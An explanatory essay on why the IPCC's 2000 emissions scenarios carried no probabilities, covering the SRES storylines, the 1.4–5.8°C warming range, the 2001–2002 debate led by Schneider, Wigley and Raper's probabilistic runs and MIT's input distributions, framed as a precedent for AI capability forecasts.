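# Climate scenarios as a precedent for AI capability ranges without probabilities

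## Emissions scenarios and the IPCC's decision in 2000 to give them no probabilities

An emissions scenario describes how much greenhouse gas the world could release over the coming decades, given assumptions about population, the economy and technology. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published forty of these scenarios and declined to say how likely any of them was. Official reports on artificial intelligence now similarly describe several levels of capability that AI systems could reach by 2030, without saying how likely each one is. Readers of both kinds of document have to decide what to prepare for without being given those probabilities. Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about leaving them out.

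### Scenarios, forecasts, projections and baselines

A scenario is a consistent description of how the future could unfold under stated assumptions, and its publisher does not claim that it will come true. A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen, with or without a probability. Both can appear on a graph as a line extending into the future, and confusing them has caused a good deal of trouble.

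Suppose an imaginary world emits 10 billion tonnes of carbon this year and its economy grows by 2 per cent a year. If the carbon released per dollar of output falls by 1 per cent a year, emissions grow by just under 1 per cent a year (1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098) and reach 13.4 billion tonnes after thirty years. If carbon per dollar falls by 3 per cent a year instead, emissions shrink by about 1 per cent a year and end at 7.3 billion tonnes. Both are scenarios, called here "the slow path" and "the fast path" after their pace of technical improvement. The arithmetic is correct for both, but it doesn't show which path the world will take. A forecaster has to say what she expects to happen, for instance that emissions in thirty years will be near 11 billion tonnes, with an 80 per cent chance that they fall between 8 and 14.

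Suppose a climate model, run on the slow path, gives a further warming of 0.6°C. That figure is a projection, the result of running a model under a given set of assumptions, and it applies only if those assumptions hold. *Agreeing to disagree* (Swart, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008), a review of how the IPCC has handled uncertainty, makes the same distinction between projections and forecasts. It defines a forecast as an attempt at the most likely description of what will happen, whereas projections generally carry no likelihood. It also notes that the IPCC's climate scientists wrote of "predicting" in 1990 and had moved to "projecting" by 1996.

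A baseline scenario is one with no new climate policy, against which analysts measure what a policy would achieve. Either path in the example can be the baseline, as long as it includes no such policy. A government that wants emissions of 7 billion tonnes in thirty years must remove 6.4 billion tonnes if it measures from the slow path and 0.3 billion if it measures from the fast one, so the choice of baseline decides how hard the task looks. A baseline need not be likely. If parliament has already voted for a carbon tax, the no-policy path will almost certainly never happen, but analysts can still measure the tax's effect against it. The looser phrase "business as usual", for the future that follows if present conduct continues, obscures this point because many readers take it to mean the likely outcome without action.

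A range of scenarios is unweighted if it gives no indication of how likely each one is. Weighting it requires probabilities, and these can't be based on observed frequencies because the twenty-first century happens only once. They have to be subjective probabilities, which express how strongly an informed person believes that something will happen. Swart and colleagues describe a long-standing division between researchers who treat probability as a property of the system under study and those who treat it as a degree of belief, and they see some of the IPCC's quarrels over future emissions as part of that division. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values by which to judge outcomes.

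### From emissions to warming

The IPCC's *Climate Change 2001*, the synthesis volume of its Third Assessment Report, describes a causal chain that begins with emissions scenarios. Each scenario uses assumptions about population, the economy and technology to project emissions. Emissions change the concentration of gases and fine particles in the atmosphere, which alters the Earth's energy balance. The size of that change, measured in watts per square metre, is called radiative forcing. Positive forcing warms the surface.

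The IPCC projected that the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide, which was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and about 368 in 2000, would reach between 540 and 970 by 2100 under six representative scenarios. Uncertainty about how much carbon the land and oceans will go on absorbing widened the range to between 490 and 1,260. Sulphate particles, which form from the sulphur dioxide that burning coal and oil releases, cool the surface. In a scenario with high sulphur emissions from coal, the surface therefore warms more slowly at first than carbon dioxide alone would imply.

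The last link depends on climate sensitivity, which is the eventual rise in global surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles, for example from 280 to 560 parts per million. In 2001 the IPCC's Working Group I, which covers physical science, judged that this rise was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, the same range as in 1990, and attributed the spread largely to clouds. The full warming arrives late because the oceans take up heat slowly. The transient climate response measures the warming at the time carbon dioxide doubles, after about seventy years of 1 per cent annual growth. The models of 2001 put it at 1.1 to 3.1°C. Two people who agree on future emissions could therefore still differ by a factor of almost three on the warming they expect.

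### Four storylines, six models, forty scenarios

The IPCC first published emissions scenarios in 1990 and replaced them in 1992 with a set of six, labelled IS92a to IS92f. Critics objected that the 1992 set relied on a single model, missed the collapse of the Soviet Union and the spread of limits on sulphur pollution, and left poor countries far behind rich ones even after a century. In 1996 the IPCC's member governments asked for a replacement. In January 1997 the IPCC appointed a writing team led by Nebojša Nakićenović of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The team grew to more than 50 members from 18 countries and produced *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which researchers call SRES, short for Special Report on Emissions Scenarios.

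Much of what outsiders know about the team's deliberations comes from the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review that draws on the minutes of its meetings. At a workshop in Paris in April 1997 the participants picked two large uncertainties. One was whether the world would put economic prosperity first (label A) or balance it against the environment (label B). The other was whether economies and institutions would go on integrating globally (label 1) or fragment into regions (label 2). Crossing them gave four storylines, which are short narratives of the century:

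- A1 is a world of very rapid growth in which poor regions catch up with rich ones and population peaks around 2050.
- A2 is a divided world with high population growth, slower innovation and lasting income gaps.
- B1 has A1's population, a shift towards services and information, and clean technology.
- B2 relies on local solutions, with middling growth in both population and income.

Six modelling groups (two in Japan, two in the United States and one each in the Netherlands and Austria) then translated each storyline into rates of growth in population, output and technical efficiency. They fed these rates into their models to compute emissions. All the scenarios built on one storyline make up a family. For each storyline, the team chose one group's run as the "marker" and asked the other groups to come close to its population, output and energy use. Of the 40 scenarios the team kept, 26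 share their family's common population and output assumptions, and 14 depart from them, mostly because a group wanted to try different ones.

The IPCC further divided the A1 family by energy source into mainly fossil (A1FI), mainly non-fossil (A1T) and balanced (A1B) groups. These have roughly the same population and wealth and differ only in their fuels. This made six groups in all, each with one illustrative scenario. The table gives the figures from each illustrative scenario and the number of scenarios the IPCC reported for each group. For comparison, in 1990 the world had 5.3 billion people and an output of 21 trillion dollars.

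| Group | Kind of world | Scenarios | Population in 2100 (billions) | World output in 2100 (trillions of 1990 US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | Fast growth on fossil fuels | 6 | 7.1 | 525 |
| A1B | Fast growth on mixed energy | 8 | 7.1 | 529 |
| A1T | Fast growth on mostly non-fossil energy | 3 | 7.0 | 550 |
| A2 | Regional, populous, unequal | 6 | 15.1 | 243 |
| B1 | Global, service-based, clean | 9 | 7.0 | 328 |
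| B2 | Regional, environmentally minded | 8 | 10.4 | 235 |

Total carbon emissions up to 2100 range from about 770 to about 2,540 billion tonnes across the scenarios. The families overlap heavily, so very different societies can produce the same emissions. Even with the same population and income, different technology assumptions make emissions vary about as much within the A1 family as they do between families. The world's wealth in 2100 is therefore a poor guide to its emissions.

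None of the 40 scenarios contains new climate policy, not even the emissions targets that governments had agreed in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The scenarios do include other policies, such as sulphur controls, and the distinction was hard to maintain. In October 1998 the modellers dropped several B variants that included explicit cuts in greenhouse gases, and someone proposed removing B1 as well. B1 stayed because none of its many interventions was an explicit limit on greenhouse gases. *Communicating uncertainty in the IPCC's greenhouse gas emissions scenarios* (Schenk and Lensink, 2007) objects that a world that acts on every environmental threat except the climate is hard to believe in. The objection is fair, but it counts more against reading B1 as a forecast than against using it as a baseline. All 40 scenarios are baselines in the sense of the example above, so any probability that someone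 gave them would hold only if governments adopted no new climate policy.

The team also left out catastrophes, so its range is wide but incomplete. Many scenarios in the literature describe economic collapse and general disorder, under titles such as "Barbarization" and "New World Disorder". Emissions in such worlds might be low simply because the economy had shrunk. The IPCC reasoned that people living through them would give little attention to greenhouse gases.

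### "Equally sound" and equally probable

The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* states in its summary for policymakers that no scenario is the most likely, the central one or the best guess, and that none represents a mean or a median. It describes the scenarios as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence" in the caption to the summary's main diagram, and the six scenario groups as "equally sound" in the text. In the longer technical summary, it also warns users against building their own "best-estimate" scenario from the set.

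The IPCC judged the scenarios "equally sound" in construction because each one fits the framework of its storyline. On this reading, a scenario is sound if its parts are consistent with each other and a competent model can reproduce it. The slow and fast paths in the imaginary world are equally sound in this sense, because both compound their growth rates correctly. A historian of energy might still have firm views on the separate question of whether carbon per dollar is more likely to fall by 1 per cent a year or by 3.

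Treating the scenarios as equally probable would also give contradictory answers, depending on whether one counts scenarios, families or groups. If each of the 40 scenarios has the same chance, the A1 world gets 17 in 40, or 42.5 per cent, because the modellers happened to run more versions of it. If each of the four families has the same chance, A1 gets 25 per cent. If each of the six groups does, A1 gets 50 per cent, since three of the groups belong to it. The number of groups was itself negotiated. The team had proposed seven, with separate A1 groups for coal and for oil and gas. Delegates at the approval meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000 merged those two, at the request of Saudi Arabia according to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program. If groups are equally probable, the merger reduced A1's share from 57 to 50 per cent, although it did not change the odds of rapid economic growth.

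The wording of SRES sometimes blurred the difference between giving the scenarios no probabilities and giving them equal ones. One chapter calls the four storylines "equally possible", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean "equally likely". The summary for policymakers says the markers are "no more or less likely than any other scenarios". Taken literally, that is a judgement of equal likelihood, although the team had renounced judgements of likelihood. Presumably they meant only that being a marker gave a scenario no extra weight. Schenk and Lensink noticed another slip, that some members of the team had described B2 as "dynamics as usual" in their own papers. The overview of the scenarios in SRES also uses that phrase, as the label for B2's technical change. Readers looking for a default future could therefore settle on B2, despite what the summary said.

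### Why the authors withheld likelihoods

The team decided at the outset not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. This matched normal practice among people who write narrative scenarios and fitted an IPCC instruction to favour no single model. The team also gave its own reasons, which were of quite different kinds.

The SRES team gave its scenarios no probabilities partly because, it argued, nobody can predict emissions a hundred years ahead. The IPCC described emissions as the product of "very complex, ill-understood dynamic systems". Over a century, one should expect breaks in technology and possibly large shifts in social values and the balance of power between states. Most of the relevant data are patchy further back than fifty years, so there is no complete record of even one past century to learn from. The 1995 evaluation of the older scenarios had found no objective basis for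 assigning likelihoods, and the SRES team reached the same conclusion about its own. The IPCC's *Scenarios*, part of the 2001 assessment of ways to cut emissions, stated as a principle that probabilities "cannot be rigorously assigned" to either the driving assumptions or a structural shift in society.

The key words in these passages are "objective" and "rigorously". The passages make a good case that no body of data could establish the probability of an A2 world. But the argument from unpredictability does not settle whether informed people could usefully state a subjective probability.

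Disagreement was the second obstacle. The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios says that its writing team agreed there could be no best guess and that "views will differ" on which storyline was more likely. The team as a whole had no judgement on the probability or desirability of the scenarios, but reactions to early drafts had shown that individuals and interest groups did. More than 50 authors had to sign a single text, and government delegates then had to accept the report and approve its summary for policymakers. These requirements help explain why the group could not endorse a single set of probabilities, but they don't show what its members privately believed.

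Experience with IS92a was a practical reason for the decision. The 1995 evaluation had recommended using all six of the older scenarios, but many studies used IS92a as their only reference case because its carbon dioxide emissions were near the middle. It was central in only a few respects, such as global population and economic growth, and some of its regional assumptions were far from the middle. To prevent this from happening again, the SRES team chose four storylines, partly because an even number has no middle, and labelled them with letters and digits instead of memorable titles.

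The pressure returned in June 1998, when climate modellers agreed to use the new set but asked for three cases, which were central emissions, high emissions and stabilisation. Their large models took too much computing time to run on dozens of scenarios. In early July the SRES team discussed the request. B2 or A1B could have been the central case, at about 15 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100, and A2 or a fossil-heavy A1 the high one, at about 30 billion. The team decided instead to provide all four markers, call none of them central and recommend that everyone use the whole set. Most later modelling still used only a few of them, typically A2 and B2 and sometimes A1B.

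According to Swart and colleagues, SRES also omitted probabilities to keep the role of human choice visible. Future emissions depend partly on what governments decide, and governments were the intended readers. Giving a probability for a high-emissions world would have meant, in part, guessing how those readers would behave, and might have made a choice look like something outside their control. This reason is weaker for SRES than it would be for a set of scenarios that included climate policy, because SRES had already excluded the decisions that mattered most, though choices about energy research, trade and development remained.

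### The range of 1.4 to 5.8°C

The scenarios reached the wider public mainly through the IPCC's projection, in its Third Assessment Report of 2001, that the global average surface temperature would rise by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. In the report's *Working Group I* volume on the physical science, the IPCC calculated this range from the 35 SRES scenarios that had complete data on greenhouse gases, using a simple climate model tuned to imitate seven much larger ones. The effective climate sensitivity of those seven models ranged from 1.7 to 4.2°C and averaged 2.8°C.

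Because the authors widened the range in steps, it is possible to see where the width comes from.

| Emissions scenarios | Climate model settings | Warming, 1990 to 2100 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six illustrative | Average of the seven models | 2.0 to 4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| Six illustrative | Least and most sensitive models | 1.4 to 5.6°C | 4.2°C |
| All 35 | Least and most sensitive models | 1.4 to 5.8°C | 4.4°C |

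With the climate model held at its average, differences in emissions alone produce a 2.5°C range of warming. The IPCC's table of model-average warming lists 1.98°C for B1, 2.54°C for A1T, 2.69°C for B2, 2.95°C for A1B, 3.79°C for A2 and 4.49°C for A1FI. Letting the climate model vary as well widens the range by 1.7°C, and including the remaining 29 scenarios raises its upper end by only 0.2°C.

The effects of emissions and climate sensitivity multiply, since a sensitive climate magnifies the difference between high and low emissions. Ratios therefore divide the range more fairly than attributing 2.5°C of its width to emissions and 1.7°C to the models. Under average settings, A1FI gives about 2.3 times the warming of B1. The span from 1.4 to 5.6°C is a factor of 4, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the models. The IPCC judged that the two sources contribute similar uncertainty by 2100.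 With emissions fixed at a draft version of A2, differences between full-scale models alone produced a range of 1.3 to 4.5°C of warming by the last decades of the century, compared with 1961 to 1990.

Emissions matter less earlier in the century. Under average settings, the six illustrative scenarios differ by only 0.65°C in 2050, while the full range across all scenarios and models is 0.8 to 2.6°C. In 2030 the coolest of the six is A2, even though its emissions are among the highest, because its coal and oil also release a lot of sulphur, which has a cooling effect.

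Sulphur also explains most of the rise in projected warming since the IPCC's previous assessment, which gave a range of about 1.0 to 3.5°C in 1996. SRES assumed that clean-air laws would lead to much lower sulphur dioxide emissions, and so less cooling. Many readers must have thought instead that researchers now expected far more carbon dioxide or a more sensitive climate.

The upper figure of 5.8°C combines the highest forcing in the set with the most sensitive of the chosen models. It is not the worst case, because the calculation was acknowledged to ignore uncertainty in the forcing itself and to exclude models with sensitivities outside the chosen span. One of those models would have raised the upper figure by several degrees. The IPCC (2007) later described this way of constructing the range as "pragmatic". A policymaker could not work out the chance of warming above 4 or 5°C from the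 published range, because the emissions scenarios behind it had no probabilities.

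## The dispute of 2001 and 2002 over whether the scenarios should carry probabilities

On 3 May 2001 *Nature* published *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, an essay by Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University. Schneider (2001) wanted to know how likely the IPCC's new range of warming was, and he thought the people who had written the emissions scenarios should have helped to answer that question. Two of them replied in July. By the end of 2002 other researchers had calculated their own probabilities, using methods based on different views of where the numbers should come from.

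### Schneider's case for probabilities

In risk analysis, a risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. A flood that would do $100 million of damage is a risk of $1 million a year if its annual chance is 1 per cent, and of $10 million a year if its annual chance is 10 per cent. Schneider applied this definition to the climate. In a 1992 treaty, governments had promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. Schneider left it to politicians to decide how much warming was dangerous, because that depends on values. But he thought they could not decide sensibly if they knew the effects of 5°C of warming without knowing whether its chance was 1 in 2 or 1 in 200.

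Schneider's next premise was that people given a range without probabilities rarely treat the likelihoods as unknown. Some treat every value between 1.4 and 5.8°C as equally likely, others settle on the middle, and people with an interest in the outcome quote whichever end suits them. Most of them know less about energy and population than the people who built the scenarios. For this reason, Schneider had urged the SRES team to supply probabilities. He accepted that these would be subjective, but thought the judgement of well-informed people was better than the guesses that would otherwise replace it.

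Even when scenarios carry no probabilities, somebody almost certainly ends up judging how likely they are. Suppose a town can enlarge its storm drains for 2 million dollars. If it keeps the old drains, it will suffer 20 million dollars of flood damage if the world warms by more than 4°C, and none otherwise. The larger drains are worth their price if the chance of such warming is above 10 per cent. A council that keeps the old drains has acted as though the chance were lower, even if nobody on it has mentioned a number. Webster, Babiker and colleagues (2002), in *Uncertainty in emissions projections for climate models*, argued more generally that scenarios and probabilities differ only in "when and by whom the judgment is made".

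The example also slightly weakens Schneider's first premise. The council only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 10 per cent, and experts who could never agree on a figure might agree on that.

### The IPCC's guidance on uncertainty

Schneider had already tried to change the IPCC's practice from within. In 2000 he and Richard Moss wrote a guidance paper for Third Assessment Report authors. Swart and colleagues summarise it in seven steps. Moss and Schneider asked authors to identify the uncertainties that mattered most to each finding, document the ranges in the literature and decide how precise the science allowed them to be. Authors should then give the end points of a range, say what portion of the possible values it covered, and describe the shape of the distribution and, if appropriate, its centre. Next, they should rate the evidence in standard terms and give a "traceable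 account" of how they had reached their estimates. Formal methods for collecting expert judgements were optional.

An author who followed the fourth of these steps could not have published the range of 1.4 to 5.8°C without indicating how much of the uncertainty it covered. The IPCC thus had two policies at once. *Building Experience with Subjective Methods*, a passage in the IPCC's 2001 assessment, defended the guidance by arguing that "science for policy" differs from science itself. It argued that policymakers need expert judgement at a particular time, even if that judgement is quite subjective, and that authors should state openly how they arrived at it. But the team that produced the emissions scenarios behind the same assessment's temperature range had refused to make any such judgement.

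Moss and Schneider's list of sources of uncertainty separates projections of human behaviour from "natural" sources such as climate sensitivity, but the seven steps in their guidance apply to both in the same way. The IPCC's Working Group I, on physical science, devised its own scale of likelihoods. Working Group II, on the impacts of climate change, largely adopted the levels of confidence that the guidance proposed. Working Group III, on emissions and ways to cut them, consisted mainly of economists and other social scientists. Swart and colleagues report that, with a few exceptions, they ignored the guidance because they felt it did not fit their view of uncertainty.

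The physical scientists' likelihoods were also less objective than they looked. When Working Group I assessed whether people had caused the observed warming, it first worked out from models and observations that the chance was above 90 per cent. It then lowered this to "more than 66 per cent" because it had doubts about the models, and did not tell readers about the adjustment.

Defining the terms also did not ensure that readers used them as intended. Swart and colleagues cite a survey that asked participants in a United Nations climate conference to put a number on the phrase "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Their answers did not depend on whether they had read the IPCC report that defined those words. Schneider had worried that readers would invent probabilities if experts gave none, but some evidently did so even when experts had provided them.

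### The reply from two SRES authors

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on SRES, replied in *Nature* on 5 July 2001 with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Their central claim was that the natural sciences' idea of probability does not apply to social change.

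They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and the frequency of each result, but nobody can run the twenty-first century again. Each possible future is also a long chain of "what if" assumptions, with later ones depending on earlier ones. For example, a country that has built its cities around cars by 2030 faces different choices in 2060 from one that has built railways.

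The parts of a scenario also depend on each other, so an analyst can't sample them independently. Grübler and Nakićenović gave the example of low fertility and high infant mortality, which seldom occur together. If each had a 50 per cent chance, an analyst who treated them as independent would give a 25 per cent chance to a combination that demographers would hardly expect to see. Grübler and Nakićenović thought that experts who offered probabilities under these conditions would be replacing real uncertainty with spurious expertise.

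The argument from repeated experiments would also rule out probabilities for climate sensitivity, because there is only one Earth, just as there is only one 21st century. Nobody can double the Earth's carbon dioxide a hundred times and count how often it warms by more than 4°C. Estimates of climate sensitivity come instead from models, observations and judgement. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005) argue in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* that anyone who predicts future temperatures, including physicists, already works with degrees of belief. Grübler and Nakićenović had a good objection to treating scenario probabilities as frequencies, but Schneider had asked for degrees of belief.

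Emissions do differ from clouds in that they depend on people's intentions. Swart and colleagues call the climate a causal system, in which the past determines the future, and society an intentional one, in which goals for the distant future can influence what people do today. If experts announced an 80 per cent chance of very high emissions, governments might be alarmed and cut them, making the forecast less likely to come true. They might also decide that cutting emissions was hopeless, which would make it more likely. Statements about climate sensitivity, by contrast, cannot change it. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, regard behaviour that responds to information in this way as largely unpredictable.

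In September *Nature* printed a reply by three Australian researchers, Barrie Pittock, Roger Jones and Chris Mitchell, titled "Probabilities will help us plan for climate change". They were concerned about engineers and planners, who without probability estimates must either put off decisions or gamble.

The argument about human choice depends on whose choice it is. The town with the storm drains can no more control world emissions than it can control the behaviour of clouds. Its engineer loses no freedom by learning that there is a 30 per cent chance of high emissions, and her drains will not affect the odds. For the governments that negotiate emissions treaties, the same figure would be partly a forecast of their own conduct. The IPCC wrote for both kinds of reader. Schneider and the Australians had a good case for giving probabilities to readers like the engineer, and Grübler and Nakićenović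 had a good case against giving them to governments.

### Wigley and Raper's 109,375 runs

Two climate scientists had meanwhile gone ahead and calculated. Tom Wigley, of the U.S. National Center for Atmospheric Research, and Sarah Raper, of the University of East Anglia, published their results in *Science* on 20 July 2001. Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, took the simple climate model that the IPCC had used for its range and gave each of five uncertain inputs a probability distribution:

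- **Emissions.** They gave each of the 35 SRES scenarios with complete data the same weight. Their stated reason was that SRES named no likeliest scenario.
- **Climate sensitivity.** The IPCC had never attached a confidence level to its range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. They assumed that it held 90 per cent of the probability, with a median of 2.6°C.
- **The carbon cycle.** They set the uncertainty so that, across all the scenarios, carbon dioxide in 2100 would span the IPCC's full range of 490 to 1,260 parts per million.
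- **Aerosols,** the fine particles that mostly cool the surface. For 1990 they took a central cooling effect of 1.3 watts per square metre, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.3 to 1.9.
- **Ocean mixing,** which controls how fast heat passes into deep water. Here too they used a central value with a range on either side.

They then cut each of the four physical distributions into slices of equal probability and used the middle value of each slice. Climate sensitivity had 25 slices and the other three had five each. Running every combination with each of the 35 emissions scenarios took 35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 model runs. Since every run had the same weight, the probability of any outcome was the share of runs that produced it.

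Wigley and Raper's median estimate of warming between 1990 and 2100 was 3.1°C, with a 90 per cent probability that warming would lie between 1.7 and 4.9°C. They gave warming a 0.6 per cent chance of exceeding 5.8°C, the top of the IPCC's range, and a 1.7 per cent chance of staying below 1.4°C, the bottom. The median implies warming of 0.28°C per decade, about five times the average rate over the previous hundred years, and they did not present the result as good news.

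The interval hardly changed as they added more sources of uncertainty.

| Uncertain inputs | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions and climate sensitivity | 1.71°C | 3.00°C | 4.71°C |
| The same, plus the carbon cycle | 1.71°C | 3.07°C | 4.84°C |
| The same, plus aerosols and ocean mixing | 1.68°C | 3.06°C | 4.87°C |

Emissions and climate sensitivity therefore account for nearly all the spread. The authors also tried a flat distribution for sensitivity instead of a humped one and got similar results. But both distributions put 90 per cent of the probability between 1.5 and 4.5°C, so the comparison tested only the shape of the assumption, not its width. The width matters more. *A Review of Uncertainties in Global Temperature Projections over the Twenty-First Century* (Knutti, Allen and colleagues, 2008) describes an analysis that began by treating every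 sensitivity between 1 and 10°C as equally likely and then compared the model runs with observed warming. That analysis gave high warming a larger probability than most other methods did.

There are other reasons to treat the figure of 0.6 per cent with care. Wigley and Raper used the middle of each slice of their distribution, so the highest climate sensitivity they ran was at the 98th percentile, which works out at about 5.2°C. Their correction of an error in the IPCC's ozone formula lowered the highest projections by up to 0.2°C. They left out abrupt changes in the climate and structural faults in the model, and said that including these could widen the interval. They also assumed for all their probabilities that governments would adopt no climate policy for a century.

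### Why the ends of the range are unlikely

Neither end of the IPCC's range could have been as likely as the middle, whatever the details, because reaching an end takes several extremes at once. If warming is the sum of two contributions, each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3°C, then three of the nine possible combinations add up to 4°C and only one adds up to 6°C, so the middle has a 33 per cent chance and the top 11 per cent. With five such contributions, the chance that all of them take their highest value is 1 in 243, or 0.4 per cent. Wigley and Raper refer here to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell-shaped distribution.

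A reader who assumed that every amount of warming between 1.4 and 5.8°C was equally likely would have made this kind of mistake. They would have put the chance of warming above 4.9°C at about 20 per cent, whereas Wigley and Raper found it to be about 5 per cent.

The calculation works only if the contributions are independent. If a common cause pushes both up or down together, the only possible totals are 2, 4 and 6°C, each with one chance in three. Emissions and climate sensitivity are nearly independent, because how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes does not depend on how people produce energy. Warming could also affect emissions, since Wigley and Raper note that rapid warming would probably lead governments to cut them, but scenarios without climate policy exclude that response by assumption.

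Independence is a poor assumption within an emissions scenario because population, income and technology influence each other, as Grübler and Nakićenović had insisted. Bell curves are therefore much easier to defend for the combination of emissions with climate physics than for the social inputs that produce the emissions.

### How the counting of scenarios sets the odds

Wigley and Raper's weakest step was to give the 35 scenarios equal weights. This looks neutral under the principle of indifference, associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, by which outcomes are equally probable if there is no reason to prefer one to another. But someone has to decide what counts as one outcome before the principle can be applied.

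In the imaginary world, emissions in thirty years are 13.4 billion tonnes of carbon on the slow path of technical improvement and 7.3 billion on the fast one. With equal weights, each path has a 50 per cent chance and average emissions are 10.4 billion tonnes. Suppose another modelling group repeats the fast path with nuclear power in place of solar and gets the same emissions. With three equally weighted scenarios, the fast path has a 67 per cent chance and the average falls to 9.3 billion. The extra model run lowers the average even though nobody has learned anything about the world.

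The same thing happens with the real scenarios. The A1 family's probability ranges from 25 to 57 per cent, depending on whether one counts families, scenarios or groups. In the IPCC's table of average model results, only A1FI, the fossil-fuel group, exceeds 4°C of warming by 2100. If every scenario in a group warms the world as much as the group's illustrative one, the chance of exceeding 4°C also depends on the counting, as follows.

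| What receives equal weight | Calculation | Chance of more than 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 4 families, with A1's share split equally between its 3 groups | 1/4 × 1/3 | 8% |
| Each of 40 scenarios | 6/40 | 15% |
| Each of 6 groups | 1/6 | 17% |
| Each of 7 groups, before delegates merged coal with oil and gas | 2/7 | 29% |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest. The IPCC also sorts the same scenarios into four categories by their total carbon dioxide emissions, and weighting those categories equally would produce another set of probabilities. Even the figure of 35 is partly arbitrary, because a scenario was not counted if its modelling group reported too few gases, and this reduced the probability of the future it described.

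In his thesis *Why six baseline scenarios?*, for which he interviewed SRES authors, Girod (2006) points out that the IPCC had one baseline scenario in 1990 and six in 2000. Weighting the scenarios in each set equally would have given the single 1990 baseline a probability of 100%.

The way a set of scenarios is divided also affects readers who do no arithmetic. Kandlikar and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people judged an event more likely after it was broken down into its components. Readers shown three versions of a rich, fast-growing world may well think such a world more probable than they would if shown only one.

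Wigley and Raper wrote that their assumption warranted further investigation, and gave reasons to think the highest scenarios less likely than the rest. Some of those scenarios imply so much ground-level ozone pollution that governments would probably act against it to protect public health, and this alone could reduce the forcing in 2100 by up to 1 watt per square metre. Severe warming might also slow the economic growth that the scenarios assume. These arguments are sensible, and they are the kind of judgement about likelihood that the SRES team had declined to make.

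Schneider returned to the problem in a 2002 editorial in *Climatic Change*. He combined SRES scenarios with different sets of climate sensitivities and counted the outcomes above 3.5°C, an illustrative threshold. The share above it depended heavily on which scenarios and sensitivities he used. He thought this made it more urgent for experts to say how likely each input was, because a joint distribution means little if no one vouches for its components.

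A rough version of the exercise is possible with the IPCC's published figures. Knutti and colleagues find that the spread of projected warming in 2100 is about the same for every scenario in relative terms. One can therefore take the average warming for each of the six illustrative scenarios and scale it down by 29 per cent for the least sensitive model and up by 25 per cent for the most sensitive. This reproduces the IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.6°C for those six scenarios; the better-known upper figure of 5.8°C comes from the full set of 35. With low, average and high warming for each scenario, there are 18 combinations, of which five, or 28 per cent, exceed 3.5°C. Leaving out A1FI as implausible lowers the share to 3 in 15, or 20 per cent, while leaving out the least sensitive model as unreliable instead raises it to 5 in 12, or 42 per cent. A negotiator might well respond differently to a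 20 per cent chance than to a 42 per cent chance.

### Distributions on the inputs at MIT

Webster and colleagues at MIT argued that scenarios are the wrong tool for measuring uncertainty, although they are useful for exploring how assumptions lead to outcomes and make it easier for authors with very different views to produce a joint report. Instead of weighting the SRES scenarios, the MIT group put probabilities on the quantities that drive emissions, such as economic growth, and used a model of the world economy to calculate the resulting emissions.

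They first asked five economists to estimate two quantities, the growth of labour productivity (expressed as economic growth) and how fast economies come to use less energy for reasons other than price. Each economist gave a median and a range for each region, and the group averaged the five distributions with equal weights. For the United States, the combined estimate of initial growth had a median of 3.3 per cent a year and a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 to 4.5. For China, the median was 5.2 per cent and the interval was 1.7 to 8.5. They took other distributions, mostly for the amount of each pollutant released per unit of economic activity, from the literature.

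There were twelve uncertain parameters in eight groups. The team treated the parameters within a group as perfectly correlated, so high growth in one region always meant high growth in all of them. They treated the groups as independent of each other. The economic model was too slow to run thousands of times, so they fitted a simpler set of equations to its results and drew 10,000 random samples from those.

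This partly answers Grübler and Nakićenović. Once the inputs are fixed, the economic model in the MIT study determines how energy use, prices and emissions fit together, so the parts of a scenario can't be combined freely. But the analysts still had to decide which inputs move together, and they chose only between perfect correlation and none.

The study also shows that setting several emissions high at once can produce an extremely unlikely scenario. Climate modellers wanted a few scenarios of known probability, and the obvious "high" case would set each of four independent groups of emissions at a level with only a 2.5 per cent chance of being exceeded. The chance of exceeding all four levels is 0.025 to the fourth power, or about 1 in 2,560,000. Webster and colleagues instead set carbon dioxide at its high level and everything else at its median given that level of carbon dioxide. They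 built a low case the same way, and a middle case with carbon dioxide at its median.

The MIT group compared its results with SRES and found that the IPCC's carbon dioxide emissions covered much of the group's 95 per cent range but lay towards its lower end. Four of the six illustrative scenarios were well below the MIT median in 2100. Even so, in the same climate model, five of the six gave at least as much warming as the MIT median of 2.2°C. The main reason is that all six assume that sulphur emissions, which cool the surface, will fall steadily after about 2040, even in poor countries. The MIT group treated countries' willingness and ability to clean up their air as uncertain, and allowed for the possibility that sulphur emissions would keep rising.

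The disagreement over sulphur is good evidence for Schneider's claim that withholding probabilities does not avoid judgements of likelihood. The SRES team included no scenario in which clean-air policy failed, and so in effect treated such a failure as not worth considering. This was a strong judgement about human behaviour, and a reader of the summary would hardly have noticed it.

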